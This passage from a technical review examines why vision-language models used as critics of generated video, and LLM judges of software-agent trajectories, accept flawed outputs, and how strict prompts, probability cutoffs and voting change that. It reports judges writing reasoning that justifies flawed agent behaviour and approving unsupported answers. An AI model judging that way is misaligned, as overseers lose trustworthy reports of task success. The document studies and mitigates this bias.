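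Removing the bias toward acceptance did not make these models good critics. The *PhysMRV* method gives the VLM a description of the events in the clip and physics rules retrieved from similar training examples. On GRASP, this cut InternVL's acceptance of impossible events from 98.7% to 35.6%, but it also cut acceptance of possible events from 98.1% to 49.9%. The bias measure c rose from −2.15 to +0.19, a slight bias toward rejection, while the sensitivity measure d' reached only 0.37.

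*PhysicsLENS* found a similar lack of ability on generated video, using 439 clips with human annotations. When asked directly whether a clip was physically plausible, many of the ten open-weight VLMs had an AUC near chance, which acceptance bias cannot explain. The clips did contain usable evidence, because simple signals computed from the video without any VLM, including one that tracks vanishing objects, reached an AUC of 0.70 for detecting violations.

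### Frontier models and vanishing objects

In *GTASA*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) tested three frontier models on videos in which people or objects might appear, disappear or turn into something else without a plausible explanation. They used 94 videos that the human raters had unanimously judged valid (45) or invalid (49), and gave the models the same instruction as the raters.

The models' accuracies are nearly identical. The published precision and recall are averages over the valid and invalid classes, so they do not show whether each model tends to accept or reject videos. However, only one set of accept and reject counts for each model fits all three figures.

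| Critic | Accuracy | Precision (averaged) | Recall (averaged) | Valid accepted, of 45 | Invalid accepted, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 56.4% | 68.9% | 54.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4% | 59.8% | 57.4% | 37 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3% | 60.2% | 56.6% | 39 | 36 |
| Majority vote | 58.5% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 34 | 28 |

Gemini and Claude accepted about 70% of the invalid videos. GPT-5.2-Pro accepted only one, but it also rejected 40 of the 45 valid videos, so it would make a poor filter too. Cudlenco and colleagues call vanishing objects and changing people blind spots for current models. That description suits Gemini and Claude better than GPT-5.2-Pro, which rejected almost everything.

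GPT-5.2-Pro may have rejected so many valid videos partly because game footage looks artificial. A game engine rendered 49 of the 94 videos, and the generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.2 produced the rest. The engine probably supplied most of the valid ones, because in the full study raters judged 69% of its videos valid, against 18% for Veo and 13% for Wan. The test cannot separate the effect of artificial-looking footage from general strictness.

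Vision-language models can also be too generous when they score video instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score a robot world model's clips of attempted tasks from 0 (failure) to 5 (success). On about 100 clips that people also scored, GPT-4o's average was about one point higher than the human average. The paper shows three clips that GPT-4o scored 5, 5 and 4 even though the scene hardly changes. The rubric allowed a 5 only if the robot clearly interacted with the target object.

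Part of the extra point may come from the scoring procedure. GPT-4o scored the two halves of each 30-second clip separately, and the system kept the higher score. Keeping the higher score gives credit for a task completed in either half, but when scores contain random errors, the higher of the two tends to be too high.

The leniency did little harm to the study's main purpose, which was to rank eight robot control policies. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their results on real robots, and adding a point to every average would not change the ranking. But leniency would harm a filter, since one that kept every clip scored 4 or 5 would have kept all three of the unchanged scenes.

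### What might cause the bias

Most video in a VLM's training data shows real events, which obey the laws of physics. Wang and colleagues argue that VLMs therefore treat clips as real and miss violations of those laws. As evidence, they show that most models reject more clips when the prompt describes the video as generated.

Wang and colleagues also showed, by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, that training data can move the threshold a long way. On a separate test, the base model accepted 69.8% of plausible videos and 35.1% of implausible ones. A version trained only on implausible videos rejected everything. Another version, trained with unmatched videos in place of some of the matched plausible and implausible pairs, accepted 99.8% of the plausible videos and 97.6% of the implausible ones. Training data can therefore create an acceptance bias, but the experiment does not show that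 real footage created the one in off-the-shelf models.

Training on real footage would explain leniency about physics better than leniency about content. Real footage includes many people who pick up a mug without drinking, so assuming that a clip is real gives no reason to think that the woman in Xu's test drank. Consistent with this, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted far fewer bad clips in that test than in *PhyDetEx*, although the two sets differ in many other ways.

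Critics may also accept flawed video because they tend to agree with the claim in the question. In many tests "yes" means accept, so agreement and acceptance look the same. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-4V to describe undesirable behaviour, agreeing with the question meant rejecting the video, and GPT-4V rejected nearly all the good ones. That result fits a tendency to agree, as does the small model in Kumar's system that accepted every claim. Weng and Huang's test of reappearing objects does not fit, since Qwen often wrongly answered "no".

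A critic's "yes" can also reflect a bias in its judgement, a preference for the answer word, or the order of the options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these effects in ten frontier models, using 20 text-only moral dilemmas. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer, and the pattern differed between models. On IntPhys2, models answer 1 for possible and 0 for impossible, and InternVL still accepted almost everything, which a preference for the digit 1 could explain but a preference for the word "yes" cannot.

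A more direct test would ask a model separately, for the same clips, whether the event is possible and whether it breaks a law of physics. If the model's main tendency is to agree, it should accept most clips under the first wording and reject most under the second. None of these video studies reports that comparison.

*PhysMRV* attributes the bias to models relying more on expectations about how a scene usually goes than on the frames. In one *PhyDetEx* clip, a dolphin hangs above the sea at a nearly constant height. LLaVA-OneVision and MiniCPM-V interpreted this as a leap out of the water, which is the usual reason a dolphin is above the sea.

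Cudlenco and colleagues provide evidence that models do more than agree with the question they are asked. When asked to describe invalid videos, the models ignored the inconsistencies and presented the content as coherent, even though a request for a description contains no claim to agree with. The explanation that models rely on their expectations about content overlaps with the one about training data, because those expectations presumably come from real footage. But such expectations could also mislead a critic about an unusual event in a real video, while assuming that the footage is real would do no harm in that case.

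### Agreement bias in judges of software agents

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied leniency on a larger scale and named it agreement bias. Their main tests use the trajectories of software agents, not generated video. The judge receives a task, such as adding the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart, along with the agent's actions and screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. The researchers used about 1,300 trajectories from web and desktop tasks and took the correct answers from the benchmarks' own checking scripts, after fixing errors in the web scripts.

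All 14 model configurations had a higher false accept rate than false reject rate. The false accept rate ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Lite. Judges often wrote reasoning that justified the flawed behaviour. In one case, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the agent's trajectory supported.

Common ways of improving a judge helped only a little. On the web tasks, step-by-step reasoning lowered the false accept rate from 56% to 53%, and a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts lowered it to 52%. Voting corrects errors only when most of the votes are right, and on failed web tasks a sampled verdict was right 48% of the time. The answer format mattered more. The usual format included a third option, "partial success", which counted as a failure. Removing that option raised the false accept rate from 53% to 64%, so critics that can only accept or reject may accept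 more failures.

The proposed remedy, self-grounded verification, splits judgement into two steps. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes criteria for a successful attempt. It then sees the full trajectory and judges it against those criteria. Because the model writes the criteria before seeing the attempt, it cannot adjust them to fit what the agent did. In one case, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of some kind bought the first search result. The ordinary judge approved, but the two-step judge objected that the agent had never compared prices.

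| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% → 90% | 66% → 49% | 1.34 → 1.31 | −1.08 → −0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 60% → 35% | 1.50 → 1.79 | −1.00 → −0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 45% → 24% | 1.68 → 1.88 | −0.71 → −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 22% → 13% | 1.85 → 2.16 | −0.15 → +0.04 |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, with the share of failures it caught rising by 25 percentage points and its accuracy by 14. All four judges in the table became stricter. Three also got better at telling successes from failures, while Gemini 2.5 Lite only became more likely to reject. The true number of false rejects may be lower than measured, because the checking scripts sometimes pass an agent that bought the first result without comparing prices, and a judge that rejects that agent is then marked wrong.

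Feedback from the ordinary judge during web tasks raised an agent's success rate from 45% to 46%, while feedback from the stricter two-step judge raised it to 54%.

Andrade and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from how pretraining stores knowledge, or from training on human approval, which can reward pleasing answers over true ones. They tested neither explanation. They found that the bias persisted across 28 scoring templates, including some with reworded labels or reordered criteria, so the exact wording is unlikely to be the main cause.

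A video critic could use the same two steps, seeing only the first frame while it lists what a correct clip must show, and then receiving the remaining frames. The study includes no generated video, so the size of any gain there is unknown. The method should help most when the critic has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it.

### Where the bias weakens or reverses

Newer models are often less lenient, at least when they judge screenshots. Across all the judges in *OSReward*, false accepts outnumber false rejects by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Those ratios exaggerate the bias somewhat, because the test contains more failed attempts than successful ones. On the full test, GPT-4o accepted 31.0% of failures and rejected 3.2% of successes, whereas GPT-5.4 accepted 13.0% and rejected 12.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash is also recent but still leans towards accepting,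 having accepted 18.2% of failures and rejected 4.3% of successes.

Difficulty affects some judges more than others. On the hard part of *OSReward*, GPT-4o accepted 83% of the failures and 91% of the successes. GPT-5.4 accepted 37% of the failures and 63% of the successes, so it became much worse at telling them apart but did not become lenient. Frontier models can also have low false accept rates on near misses in generated video, as GPT-5.4-mini did in Xu's test.

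Leniency is also a poor guide to a judge's quality. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) compares 16 VLMs that rate the physical quality of videos. It splits them at the median into eight strict judges and eight lenient ones, so the labels are relative to this group. The two halves agreed with human ratings almost equally well on average, but among the strict judges alone, the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.42.

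Giving a critic a reference to compare against may reduce its dependence on expectations. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), VLMs check AI-generated product advertisements against catalogue photos. On 120 scenes, the main judge's fidelity score separated defective scenes from clean ones with an AUC of 0.84, and the best open VLM reached 0.73 with the same prompt and photos. Both results are well above chance, but they do not show what threshold either model uses to accept or reject a scene.

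One filter for generated robot video was clearly strict. *EVO-WAM* (2026) accepts a clip only if the robot's actions pass some preliminary checks and at least two of three VLM votes are favourable. On 700 clips, it accepted 12.8% of the bad ones and rejected 35.6% of the good ones, which gives a c of +0.38. The preliminary checks and the voting rule may account for some of that strictness. A clip counts as good only if replaying its actions in a simulator completes the task, and the VLM cannot see that result. In one example, the generated video shows a stapler reaching a scale, but in the simulator the stapler stays on the table. Accepting such a clip counts as a false accept, even though the critic judged the video correctly.

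## What an instruction to be strict changes

A stricter critic accepts fewer clips of any kind, so almost by definition it accepts fewer bad ones. A developer needs to know whether it also keeps more good clips than raising the acceptance threshold alone would. The critic from the first section accepts 90% of good clips and 20% of bad ones, with a d' of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. If its threshold c rises to +0.5 and its d' stays the same, it accepts 71% of good clips and 6% of bad ones. Its false accept rate falls by more than two thirds, but it is no better at telling good clips from bad.

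### Four ways to make a critic stricter

Developers can use the prompt to tell the model to judge strictly or to count doubtful cases as failures. They can also tell it that the clip is generated, which suggests that the clip may contain faults. Either change alters the text the model reads with the frames, so it could affect how well the model separates good clips from bad ones, as well as its threshold for accepting a clip.

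Instead of changing the prompt, a developer can change the rule that turns the model's output into a verdict. One rule accepts a clip only if the model gives "yes" a high probability, such as 0.8. This doesn't change how the critic ranks the clips, so the AUC stays the same. Another rule runs the critic several times and requires several accepts. Voting can improve discrimination a little because it averages out random differences between runs, but requiring unanimity mostly makes acceptance harder.

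Working systems often mix these methods, which makes it difficult to say what any one of them contributed.

### Asking for strictness in words

StoryEval, the 2024 benchmark that scores generators by the share of story events they complete, is an early example of such a mixture. Wang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the main critic, noticed that VLM scores were sometimes too high, especially for blurry clips where the action was hard to make out. They suspected that VLMs trained mostly on real footage perform poorly on noisy generated frames.

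The prompt told GPT-4o twice to judge "very strictly", and to count an event as not completed if it was blurry, vague or hard to identify. It also ruled out events performed by the wrong person. If the story has one man dribble a basketball and then throw it, a throw by a different man does not count. In an earlier step, GPT-4o described the frames and was warned that the video might be generated. GPT-4o judged every clip three times, and an event counted only if it was accepted every time.

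Wang and colleagues write that the strict wording brought StoryEval's verdicts closer to human verdicts. However, their published comparison varies only how the three runs are combined, so it does not measure the effect of the wording. The human annotators received the same precautions without the emphasis on strictness, because people turned out to be conservative already.

Different critics also apply different thresholds when given the same instruction. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, the second critic in StoryEval, gave all 11 generators higher completion rates than GPT-4o did, averaging 24% against 19%. Part of that gap may come from the voting rule, since LLaVA-OneVision needed only two accepts. In the mug-and-sip test, Xu's prompt described each of the three critics as a "strict video verifier", but their thresholds still ranged from −0.44 to +0.28, and two of the three leaned towards accepting.

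A direct test would give one critic the same generated clips under two prompts that differ only in the request for strictness, and would count both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected clips. Both prompts would have to define a completed event in the same way. Otherwise, a clip that is good under one prompt may be bad under the other.

### Strict wording in judges of text

Studies of language models that judge text have varied the wording more systematically. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models a written safety policy and records of what software agents had done, and asked whether the behaviour was safe or unsafe. Each model judged 200 records under a strict policy and under a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but any violation counted as unsafe under the strict policy, while only clear and significant violations did under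 the lenient one.

Changing the policy from strict to lenient flipped 32% of the verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, 59% from GPT-5.6-sol and 70.5% from DeepSeek-V3.2. Across the five models, 515 of the 516 flips were from unsafe to safe. Repeating an identical prompt changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts, so chance cannot explain the shift.

These flips show that the threshold moved a long way, but they are not errors, because each policy defines its own right answers. They cannot show whether discrimination changed without a count of how many flipped cases were bad by a fixed standard. People's strict and lenient labels differed for half of the records in the pool that Weng and colleagues drew on, so flip rates of 59% to 70.5% in three of the models suggest that those models moved further than people did.

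Forceful language alone had a much smaller effect. When the researchers changed only "must not" to "should avoid", the share of flipped verdicts was between 2.5 percentage points lower and 6.1 points higher than in identical reruns. Most of the large shift therefore probably came from redefining which violations count. If video critics behave the same way, the sentence about blurry events in the StoryEval prompt may have affected verdicts more than the words "very strictly".

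Judges can also become stricter by accident. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy without changing their content flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the prompt did. A difference of a few points between a strict video prompt and a neutral one could therefore come from length or layout.

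*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured a trade-off between false accepts and false rejects. Ten models judged whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct, with access to the reference answers. Across all prompts and settings, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their errors were false accepts. With a long prompt that included principles, examples and a reasoning procedure, 52.4% were.

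Nine of the ten models became stricter with the longer prompts, while accuracy hardly changed. At the average accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 answers. With the minimal prompt, about 17 of these would be false accepts and 4 would be false rejects, compared with about 11 and 10 with the long prompt. This pattern is consistent with a higher threshold for accepting an answer, but the prompts differed in several ways, and the results don't show which difference was responsible. The answer key also came partly from agreement among the judges, which weakens the claim that accuracy stayed the same. Changing the model moved the share of errors that were false accepts by as much as 56 percentage points, about twice the effect of the longer prompt.

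### Telling the model that a clip is generated

For video, the most informative experiment is one in the *PhyDetEx* study, because it gives both error rates under each prompt. Wang and colleagues used clips from Impossible Videos, an earlier benchmark, and took 535 generated clips that break physical laws and 650 real recordings. They put the question from their main test to VLMs under three conditions. C1 gave no information about where the clip came from, C2 suggested that it might be AI-generated, and C3 stated that it was. None of the prompts asked for strictness. (The C2 prompt as printed contains both the "may be" and the "is" wording, so the hint may have been stronger than intended.)

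The published figures are accuracies on each kind of clip. Converting them gives the following values for C1, C2 and C3 in turn.

| Critic | Plausible accepted | Implausible accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 77% → 75% → 48% | 48% → 31% → 13% | 0.79 → 1.17 → 1.10 | −0.34 → −0.08 → +0.59 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 78% → 60% → 52% | 35% → 18% → 10% | 1.16 → 1.17 → 1.35 | −0.19 → +0.33 → +0.64 |
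| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74% → 72% → 70% | 47% → 38% → 35% | 0.72 → 0.90 → 0.90 | −0.28 → −0.13 → −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95% → 87% → 82% | 54% → 47% → 39% | 1.51 → 1.19 → 1.21 | −0.86 → −0.53 → −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88% → 89% → 87% | 49% → 50% → 44% | 1.23 → 1.22 → 1.28 | −0.58 → −0.62 → −0.49 |

Little of InternVL2.5-26B's apparent improvement came from better discrimination. Between C1 and C3, its accuracy on implausible clips rose from 65.2% to 90.5%, while its accuracy on plausible clips fell from 78.0% to 51.5%. If its d' had stayed at 1.16 and only the threshold had moved, it would have rejected 89% of the implausible clips and accepted 48% of the plausible ones. The gain in d' therefore added about two percentage points on implausible clips and four on plausible ones. If we treat the two conditions as separate samples, the change in c is about 14 times its standard error, and the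 change in d' is about 1.5 times its standard error.

All five models had a higher threshold under C3 than under C1, by 0.52 on average. The average change in d' was only 0.09, and for Qwen2.5-VL-32B d' fell. InternVL2.5-8B shows the strongest evidence of a real gain in discrimination. The weaker hint in C2 cut its false accepts from 48% to 31% and lowered its acceptance of plausible clips by only two points, which raised d' from 0.79 to 1.17. The explicit statement in C3 then made the model stricter but did not further improve its discrimination.

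The extra strictness could still help when good clips are scarce. If one clip in ten were good, the 26B model's precision would rise from 20% under C1 to 38% under C3, but the model would discard nearly half of the good clips.

Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMs have a latent understanding of physics that they apply only when they suspect a video is generated. They cite as support that the explanations also improved. Another language model scored how well each explanation matched the correct reason, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the 26B model's average rose from 2.9 to 3.76. But a critic that accepts an implausible clip usually has no violation to explain, so the average can rise just because the critic rejects more clips. The share of implausible clips that this model rejected grew by 39% and its score by 30%, so more frequent rejection could account for the higher score at least as well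 as better explanations could.

The choice of clips also limits the result, because every implausible clip was generated and every plausible one was real. A model that became more likely to reject anything that looked generated would have improved its d' without detecting a single violation of physics. The statement in C3 was also false for every plausible clip, and it may have less effect on a model when the footage looks real. In a working filter, all the clips are generated, so false rejects could be even more common than in the table.

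The published figures for two of the Qwen models are also inconsistent. In the main results of *PhyDetEx*, where the prompt should match C1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the same accuracies as it does under C3 in the table of conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B catches 63.2% of the implausible clips in the main results but only 46.0% under C1. Measured against the main results, C3 would barely change either model's threshold. The figures for the two InternVL models and Qwen2.5-VL-72B agree across the tables, so there is firm evidence that the prompt shifted the InternVL models' thresholds a great deal and the largest Qwen model's very little.

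If generated clips break physical laws more often than real ones, a critic should lower its odds that a clip is good when told that the clip is generated. An ideal critic would raise its threshold to match the change in the base rate. For example, if a critic had assumed even odds and is then told that only one clip in ten is good, it should divide its odds for every clip by nine.

Language models do not make this adjustment accurately, at least with text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models, trained only to continue text, and their post-trained versions, also trained to act as assistants. The models classified German texts as written by people or AI, sometimes with a stated base rate. The base models adjusted their odds by less than the stated rate called for, while most of the post-trained versions adjusted them by more. The VLMs that serve as critics are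 post-trained too. If they over-adjust in the same way, being told "this video is generated" could make them stricter than the share of bad clips justifies, though that cue is vaguer than a number.

### Requiring a higher probability of "yes"

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains robots partly on generated video. A world model generates clips of a robot attempting tasks such as scooping peanuts into a bowl, and Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned on real attempts, judges from 16 frames whether each attempt succeeded. Guo, Lee and colleagues found that the model's direct yes/no answers were too optimistic, so they keep a clip only when the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8.

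They checked the rule on 40 trajectories that they had labelled by hand. The direct answers gave these counts:

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Failed attempts | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The false accept rate was 44% and the false reject rate 32%, which gives a d' of 0.61 and a c of −0.17. With so few cases, the standard error of d' is about 0.4, so even the conclusion that the critic beats chance is uncertain. Guo and colleagues report that the 0.8 cutoff substantially reduced the number of false accepts.

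The cutoff cannot have reduced the false rejects. If the direct answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable, every attempt that passes the 0.8 cutoff would also have received a direct "yes". The critic can accept at most the same 15 successes, so the false reject rate is at least 32%. We can roughly estimate the loss from the equal-width bell curves in the first section. With a d' of 0.61, a threshold strict enough to bring false accepts down to 10% would keep only about 25% of the successes. A robot developer who can easily generate hundreds of attempts may accept that loss, because a failed attempt labelled as a success teaches the robot the wrong thing.

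The cutoff applies to the probability the model gives a word, and models differ in how they spread their probabilities, so a cutoff of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the accepted clips are good. If a critic gives nearly every clip a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05, a cutoff of 0.8 changes almost nothing. For another critic, it may remove most of the accepts. The developer has to choose the cutoff using clips with known labels.

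Even then, the method works only if the graded score ranks the clips usefully. In a pilot study by Laubrock, four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short chat messages, using five versions of the prompt. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any version. Yet the confidence ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a different cutoff would have recovered many of the missed messages. The AUC for GPT-5.4-mini was only between 0.20 and 0.34, which means its ratings ranked the messages mostly backwards. Making it answer "AI" more or less often could not have fixed that.

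For a critic that ranks clips well, a probability cutoff is easier to tune than strict wording. The developer can store the probabilities from one run and work out both error rates at every cutoff, whereas each new wording requires another run and has an effect that is hard to predict. Strict wording is worth using only if it improves the ranking, which a developer can check by comparing the AUC under the two prompts on the same clips.

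### Requiring several accepts

StoryEval provides the clearest figures for voting on generated video. Wang and colleagues collected three GPT-4o verdicts on every event and combined them in four ways. They compared the resulting completion rates with human annotators' rates, using two measures of rank agreement (1 is a perfect match) and the mean gap between the scores.

| Rule for three runs | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ | Mean gap to human scores |
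|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| At least one accept | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| At least two accepts | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Three accepts | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

A majority vote did no better than the plain average, while requiring unanimity cut the gap from 0.14 to 0.05. If the critic's errors had been mostly random, the majority vote should have helped, since it corrects occasional errors in both directions. The pattern fits a critic that was too lenient and needed a higher threshold.

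A smaller gap in completion rates does not prove that individual verdicts improved, because a false accept on one event can cancel a false reject on another. The better rankings are stronger evidence. The 11 generators form 55 pairs, and the rise in Kendall's τ from 0.75 to 0.93 means that about two pairs are in the wrong order instead of seven. But a threshold shift could also produce that improvement. GPT-4o was most lenient with blurry clips, which probably favoured the generators that made the blurriest video, and a stricter rule would remove that advantage.

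These figures probably overstate how well the method would agree with people on new prompts. Wang and colleagues cut StoryEval from about 500 prompts to 423 by removing those on which GPT-4o's verdicts agreed only weakly with human verdicts, those GPT-4o often refused to judge, and those about facial expressions. They used the same human annotations to select the prompts and to measure the agreement.

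Taking three votes from a critic helps far less than it would if the votes were independent. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of good clips and 20% of bad ones, and its three verdicts on a clip are independent. It would accept a bad clip all three times with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, and a good clip with a probability of 73%. Requiring three acceptances would then raise d' from 2.12 to about 3.0 just by repeating the question.

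The verdicts are not independent, because every run uses the same model on the same frames and so tends to miss the same flaws. Suppose that 15% of the bad clips contain a flaw that the critic misses in 95% of its runs, and that it accepts each of the other bad clips in only 7% of its runs. Its false accept rate on a single run is then about 20%. Requiring three accepts in a row would lower that to about 13%, rather than the 0.8% expected from independent verdicts, because the clips with the commonly missed flaw would usually pass all three runs.

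Judges of computer tasks also repeat their errors in this way. In *OSReward*, rerunning the same judge with some randomness in its sampling flipped 6–9% of the verdicts. The most accurate judge in that test was wrong about 10% of the time. If its errors were independent from run to run, it would change its verdict on about 18% of the attempts (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and a less accurate judge would do so more often. The observed rate is at most half that, so much of each judge's error recurs on the next run.

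For direct verdicts, votes from one model are also closely related to a probability cutoff. If a model gives "yes" a probability p and the developer samples its answer three times, the chance of three accepts is p × p × p. That chance passes one half when p is about 0.79, so requiring three accepts works like a noisy version of the 0.8 cutoff in *VLAW*, but takes three runs instead of one. Reading the probability once gives the same information without the sampling noise. Repeated runs are more useful when the critic reasons before its verdict, because each run can then produce a different rationale that includes something absent from the others.

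## Near misses and events the sampled frames do not show

A critic's false accept rate depends on what is wrong with the bad clips. If the prompt is "a woman drinks from a mug", a clip of a dog on a beach is easy to reject, because almost any frame shows the mismatch. A near miss, such as a clip in which the woman picks up the mug, holds it and looks out of the window, is harder to reject because it contains everything in the prompt except the drinking.

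When a test set contains several kinds of failure, the overall false accept rate is the average of the rates for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. Suppose a critic accepts 4% of unrelated clips and 19% of near misses. At the same threshold, its overall rate is 5.5% if 90% of the bad clips are unrelated and 10% are near misses, but 17.5% if those proportions are reversed.

### Clips of something else

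*PhysVidBench* includes the largest test of the easy case. A captioning VLM describes each clip, and a language model answers yes/no questions from the descriptions. "Yes" always means that the clip shows what the prompt implies. As a control, the researchers paired each set of questions with a clip the same generator had made for a different prompt. They asked all 4,123 questions about clips from each of 12 generators, and between 2.8% and 5.1% of the answers were "yes", depending on the generator and question type. For Wan2.1-14B, the share fell from about 34% on the matching clips to about 4% on the mismatched ones. An unrelated clip can satisfy some questions by chance, so the actual rate of false accepts is probably even lower.

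The control rules out a general tendency to answer "yes", but it is weak evidence about near misses. Descriptions of unrelated clips do not mention a mug, whereas a near miss really does show the woman lifting the mug, so one wrong phrase in its description is enough to add the sip. The captioner writes eight descriptions per clip, and the language model answers "yes" if any one of them supports the claim. If each description had an independent 2% chance of wrongly including the sip, about 15% of near misses would pass. The descriptions do vary. In one published example, the white substance on a toothbrush is probably toothpaste in some descriptions, paint in others and a cleaning agent in another.

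### How Xu made near misses

Xu wrote 40 prompts that each describe two events, such as opening a door and then walking through it, or picking up a kettle and then pouring water into a cup. To generate the good clips, Xu gave Wan2.2 both events. For the near misses, Xu replaced the second event with a neutral filler, so that the person stands in the doorway or just holds the kettle. Xu always gave the critic the second event as the requirement.

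In a third of the filler clips, the generated person completed the event anyway. Holding a mug turned into drinking, and opening a laptop turned into typing. Adding an explicit denial to the prompt, such as "she never drinks", made no difference. The prompts could not be used as labels, so Xu labelled the clips by eye from six frames each. Xu also dropped four prompts whose outcome could not be judged, including one where the candle was already burning at the start. Of the 180 generated clips, 50 good ones and 59 bad ones remained, covering 36 prompts.

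A quick sip could fall between those six frames and still appear in one of the 16 that the critics received. The scoring would then count a correct verdict as a false accept. If this happened with three of the 11 bad clips that Qwen3-VL-8B accepted, its false accept rate would be 14% instead of 19%.

The good and bad clips also differ in content, because eleven prompts supplied only good clips and three supplied only bad ones. For several of the eleven, every filler clip showed the event, so the near misses leave out some of the actions that Wan2.2 completed most often.

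### How many near misses the critics accepted

For the results in the table, the critics received only the frames and the requirement. In the same study, adding a log of the generation process made the three Qwen models accept most of the bad clips.

| Critic | Good / bad clips | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 / 59 | 96% | 17% | 2.70 | −0.40 |
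| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 / 59 | 96% | 19% | 2.63 | −0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 / 59 | 82% | 7% | 2.39 | +0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 / 59 | 98% | 12% | 3.23 | −0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 / 34 | 88% | 9% | 2.52 | +0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16 / 10 | 88% | 10% | 2.46 | +0.05 |

Xu also tested DeepSeek-V4, giving it Qwen3-VL-8B's frame-by-frame description of each clip instead of the frames. It accepted 79% of the good clips and 6% of the bad ones.

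These false accept rates are far below the 38% to 90% for untuned open models on the physics test in *PhyDetEx*, perhaps because a missing event is easier to detect than a violation of physics.

Qwen3-VL-32B has a low false accept rate because its threshold is stricter, as explained in the first section. With a threshold strict enough to accept only 7% of the bad clips, Qwen3-VL-8B would still accept about 88% of the good ones, compared with 82% for the larger model. That gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The figures for Claude Opus 5 are even less certain. It accepted one of ten bad clips, which is consistent with a true false accept rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

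For comparison, Xu used recorded clips of ten human actions and asked the Qwen models whether each clip showed a particular wrong action. When that action was the most similar of the ten, such as applying eye makeup instead of lipstick, the models accepted it for 10% to 15% of clips. When it was unrelated, they accepted it for at most 7%, even when accompanying text supported it. The near misses were therefore about as hard to reject as similar actions when the models judged from the frames alone.

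The critics made more errors when checking whether two shots showed the same person in the same clothes. Each critic was given eight frames from each shot. To create mismatched pairs, Xu joined the first half of one clip to the second half of another made from the same prompt, which usually kept the scene but changed the actor or the outfit. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 8 of the 17 mismatched pairs, Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 5, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 3 and Claude Opus 5 accepted none. All four accepted every matching pair. With the same general instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B had a false accept rate of 47% for mismatched pairs and 19% for missing events.

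### Errors in the middle of an event

Some near misses look right at the beginning and the end. A toy car may start at the entrance of a maze and finish at the exit, but drive through a wall on the way. Weng and Huang tested such errors with their puzzles about cups and switches. Some false histories began with the ball visibly under the wrong cup, while others were wrong only between a correct beginning and end. The models scored each history without writing any reasoning, and the researchers counted how often the true history scored higher than the false one. Chance alone would produce that result half the time.

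The true history won 85–96% of the comparisons when the false one had a visibly wrong start, but only 46–58% when the start and end matched. For Qwen3-VL-32B on the cup puzzles, the share fell from 93.5% to 50%. These ranges cover six combinations of model and puzzle that passed preset checks. One check required such a drop, so other combinations may show a smaller one, as GLM-4.5V did on the switch puzzles (77% to 61%). A developer who tested these models only on visibly wrong starts would wrongly conclude that they could follow the swaps.

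The choice of wrong answers in a test can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. Weng and Huang used recorded video with false statements that either denied an event or changed a detail, and they treated the changed details as the errors that mattered. They compared two ways of choosing among eight configurations (four models, each with and without reasoning). On new videos, the configuration chosen for its accuracy on denials got 54.1% of the changed-detail comparisons right, while the one chosen for its accuracy on changed details got 63.0%. The difference was 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 15.3.

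Selecting a model by its accuracy on denials always picked InternVL3.5-38B with direct verdicts. Its accuracy on denials was 86.5% with the video and 74.6% without it. Most of its success therefore came from a general preference for statements that something happened, which doesn't help when both statements describe the event as having happened.

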